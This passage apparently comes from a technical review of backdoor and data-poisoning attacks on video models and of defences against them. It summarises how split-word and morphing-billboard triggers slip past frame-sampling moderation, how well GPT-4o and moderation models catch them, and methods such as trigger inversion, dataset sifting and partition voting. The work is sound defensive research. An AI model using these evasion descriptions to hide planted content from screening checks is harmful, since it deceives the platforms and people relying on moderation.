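Models that accept both images and text could screen far more footage than people can. *BadVideo* tested such models on the output of backdoored video generators. In one attack, an offensive word appears in two halves at different times, so no single frame contains all of it. In another, a billboard in the background gradually changes into an insult. Video services often check single frames, and according to the paper, OpenAI's Sora checked one frame per second.

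The researchers told GPT-4o that harmful content might be spread over time and gave it different numbers of frames.

| Frames | Videos detected | Tokens per video | Seconds per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 360 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 12% | 615 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 20% | 1,140 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 25% | 2,170 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 52% | 4,214 | 12.6 |

Without the hint about time, GPT-4o's detection rate was 12%. Two models designed for content moderation found nothing, with or without the hint. The paper gives no false alarm rate for these tests. In a separate test, the researchers asked models to find objects that the written prompt hadn't requested, and the models flagged 18% of backdoored videos and 22% of clean ones.

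To measure how well the attack worked, the researchers also gave a multimodal model all the frames and had it check for the planted content, which it found in 80% to 96% of the triggered videos. It helped that the model was told what to look for, since a dataset maintainer wouldn't know what had been planted. A faint texture in a training clip is also harder to recognise than a word or a billboard.

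At 12.6 seconds per video, screening Kinetics-700-2020 one clip at a time would take about 2,270 hours, longer than watching it, and use 2.7 billion tokens. A company could run many copies of the screening model at once, so the price probably matters more than the time. The screening models date from 2024 and early 2025. Much stronger models now exist and probably have higher detection rates, but someone would have to test them on poisoned training clips to confirm this.

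Specialised detectors also missed many backdoored samples in a newer test of video generators. *BadAction* (2026) poisoned a generator that responds to a user's actions, such as moving through a scene. The paper tested two existing detectors on 100 backdoored and 100 clean samples, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. One caught 50% of the backdoored samples and the other caught 18%.

### Checks that keep the order of events

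In their late 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues conclude that video needs defences that take time into account. The event-camera study by Riaño and colleagues shows the problem with methods that don't. They adapted Neural Cleanse to recordings with 16 time steps. One version searched for a single pattern and copied it to every step, so it couldn't represent a trigger based on timing.

Their other version searched for only 16 values, compared with 4.8 million. Each value made the activity in one step stronger or weaker. This search can't reproduce their trigger exactly, because scaling the activity changes the number of events, but it can reveal that a class responds to a sudden burst.

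Their simplest detector counted the events in each step and needed no model. A similar check on ordinary video could measure the average brightness of every frame and look for a regular wave. It might find the brightness triggers in the face-video studies, though flickering lights would cause false alarms. It would probably miss the moving stripes used by Li and colleagues, because light and dark stripes cancel out in the average.

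Some defences process a whole clip before the model receives it. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (2026) tests one of these, VideoPure, alongside ten image defences that treat each frame separately. These methods try to clean altered test videos, so they don't remove a backdoor from the model. They might weaken a faint trigger enough to stop it working, but the study doesn't test this, since it covers attacks on unpoisoned models.

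### Searching for likely triggers

A defender can also make trigger inversion take less computation by searching only for certain kinds of trigger. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) does this for images, using only the model's outputs and a few clean examples. The defender chooses a family of triggers, such as patches or warping, and the program makes random changes to a trigger from that family. It keeps changes that help and occasionally accepts one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck.

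The attack success rate is a poor guide for this search, because a small improvement to the trigger often changes no predictions. The program therefore uses a smoother measure. If δ(x) is the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, with the trigger present, the measure is the average over clean examples of

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ(x))).

It rises whenever the target class's score increases relative to that of the highest-scoring other class, even if the prediction stays the same. When λ is large, it nearly equals the attack success rate.

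Popovic and colleagues separated clean from backdoored models almost perfectly in most of their tests. The main exception was the tests with patches on handwritten digits, where a patch could cover enough of the image to make it look like a different digit, so clean models also appeared to have backdoors.

This approach could suit some video triggers. Just three numbers describe a brightness wave (its strength, speed and starting point), and lag and blur also take few. But the defender has to think of the right family, and a pattern made from thousands of unknown frequencies would be hard to find even then. Li and colleagues considered UNICORN, a more general method that also tries to discover the family, but found that it took too much computation to run on video.

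Most image defences have had little testing under realistic conditions. Of the 183 papers Abad and colleagues reviewed, over 73% tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has larger pictures and a thousand classes. About 58% considered an attacker who knew about the defence. Only around 5% reported how long the defence took to run, which is a particular problem for anyone applying these defences to video.

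In their own tests, which took more than 170 days of computing, Abad and colleagues found that only Meta-Sift worked well on ImageNet-1K. This defence, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, kept attack success at or below 1% and clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, it reduced average clean accuracy to 13% or less. Distillation performed fairly well on CIFAR-100 but ruined accuracy on ImageNet-1K. They used every defence with its default settings, so careful tuning might have given better results.

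### A guarantee by voting

Some defences offer a mathematical guarantee that a limited number of poisoned clips cannot change a prediction. For example, a developer can divide the training clips into separate groups, train a model on each group and count each model's prediction as a vote. Each poisoned clip then affects only one model. If an attacker alters 30 clips, at most 30 votes can change, and each changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two. A prediction with a lead of more than 60 votes therefore cannot change.

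Small video datasets are difficult to split among many models. The eye-makeup class in UCF-101 has 101 training clips, so if a developer divided them among 100 models, each would get about one example of that action. The developer could start from a pretrained backbone, but the guarantee against poisoning wouldn't cover poison in the backbone.

Grouping clips by source video would help against an attacker who uploads poisoned videos. In UCF-101, 30 poisoned clips could come from about six uploads. If all the clips from one upload go to the same model, six uploads can change at most six votes, so a lead of more than 12 votes is enough to keep the prediction the same.

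### What maintainers and users can do now

Abbasi and colleagues recommend combining several defences, because each one misses some attacks. For a dataset maintainer, the easiest check is to count the clips in each class. This would have exposed the attacks in both 2023 studies, but it can't detect a clean-label attack.

People can also find poisoned clips by watching the labelled videos with the sound on, which should catch most wrong labels but not faint triggers. This is practical for UCF-101 and laborious but possible for Kinetics. For collections too large to watch, hashes and records of each video's source can at least reveal later changes.

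Spectral signatures is worth running on each class after that. Its result on the 2020 attack is the best of any of these defences on poisoned video, but it comes from one target class and one kind of trigger. Automatically deleting the highest-scoring clips would discard a third of a clean class, so a maintainer could instead watch them and check whether many came from the same uploader.

Someone who receives only a finished model has fewer options. Trigger inversion can expose a backdoor, but a normal result is weak evidence that the model is clean, since the method missed both the optimised patch and the temporal pattern. The user can also add blur, lag, compression damage and slow brightness waves to about fifty clips of different actions. An unpoisoned model will make various mistakes. If the model has a backdoor that works 97% of the time and the user happens to reproduce its trigger,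 nearly all fifty clips will get the same label. This test is inferred from the published success rates, and none of the three main studies tried it.

If a user finds a backdoor, it is safest to get a different model or train a new one on checked data, because the repairs tested so far often leave the backdoor working. A user who has to keep the model could combine it with an independently trained audio network, which gives partial protection if the backdoor affects only the picture.
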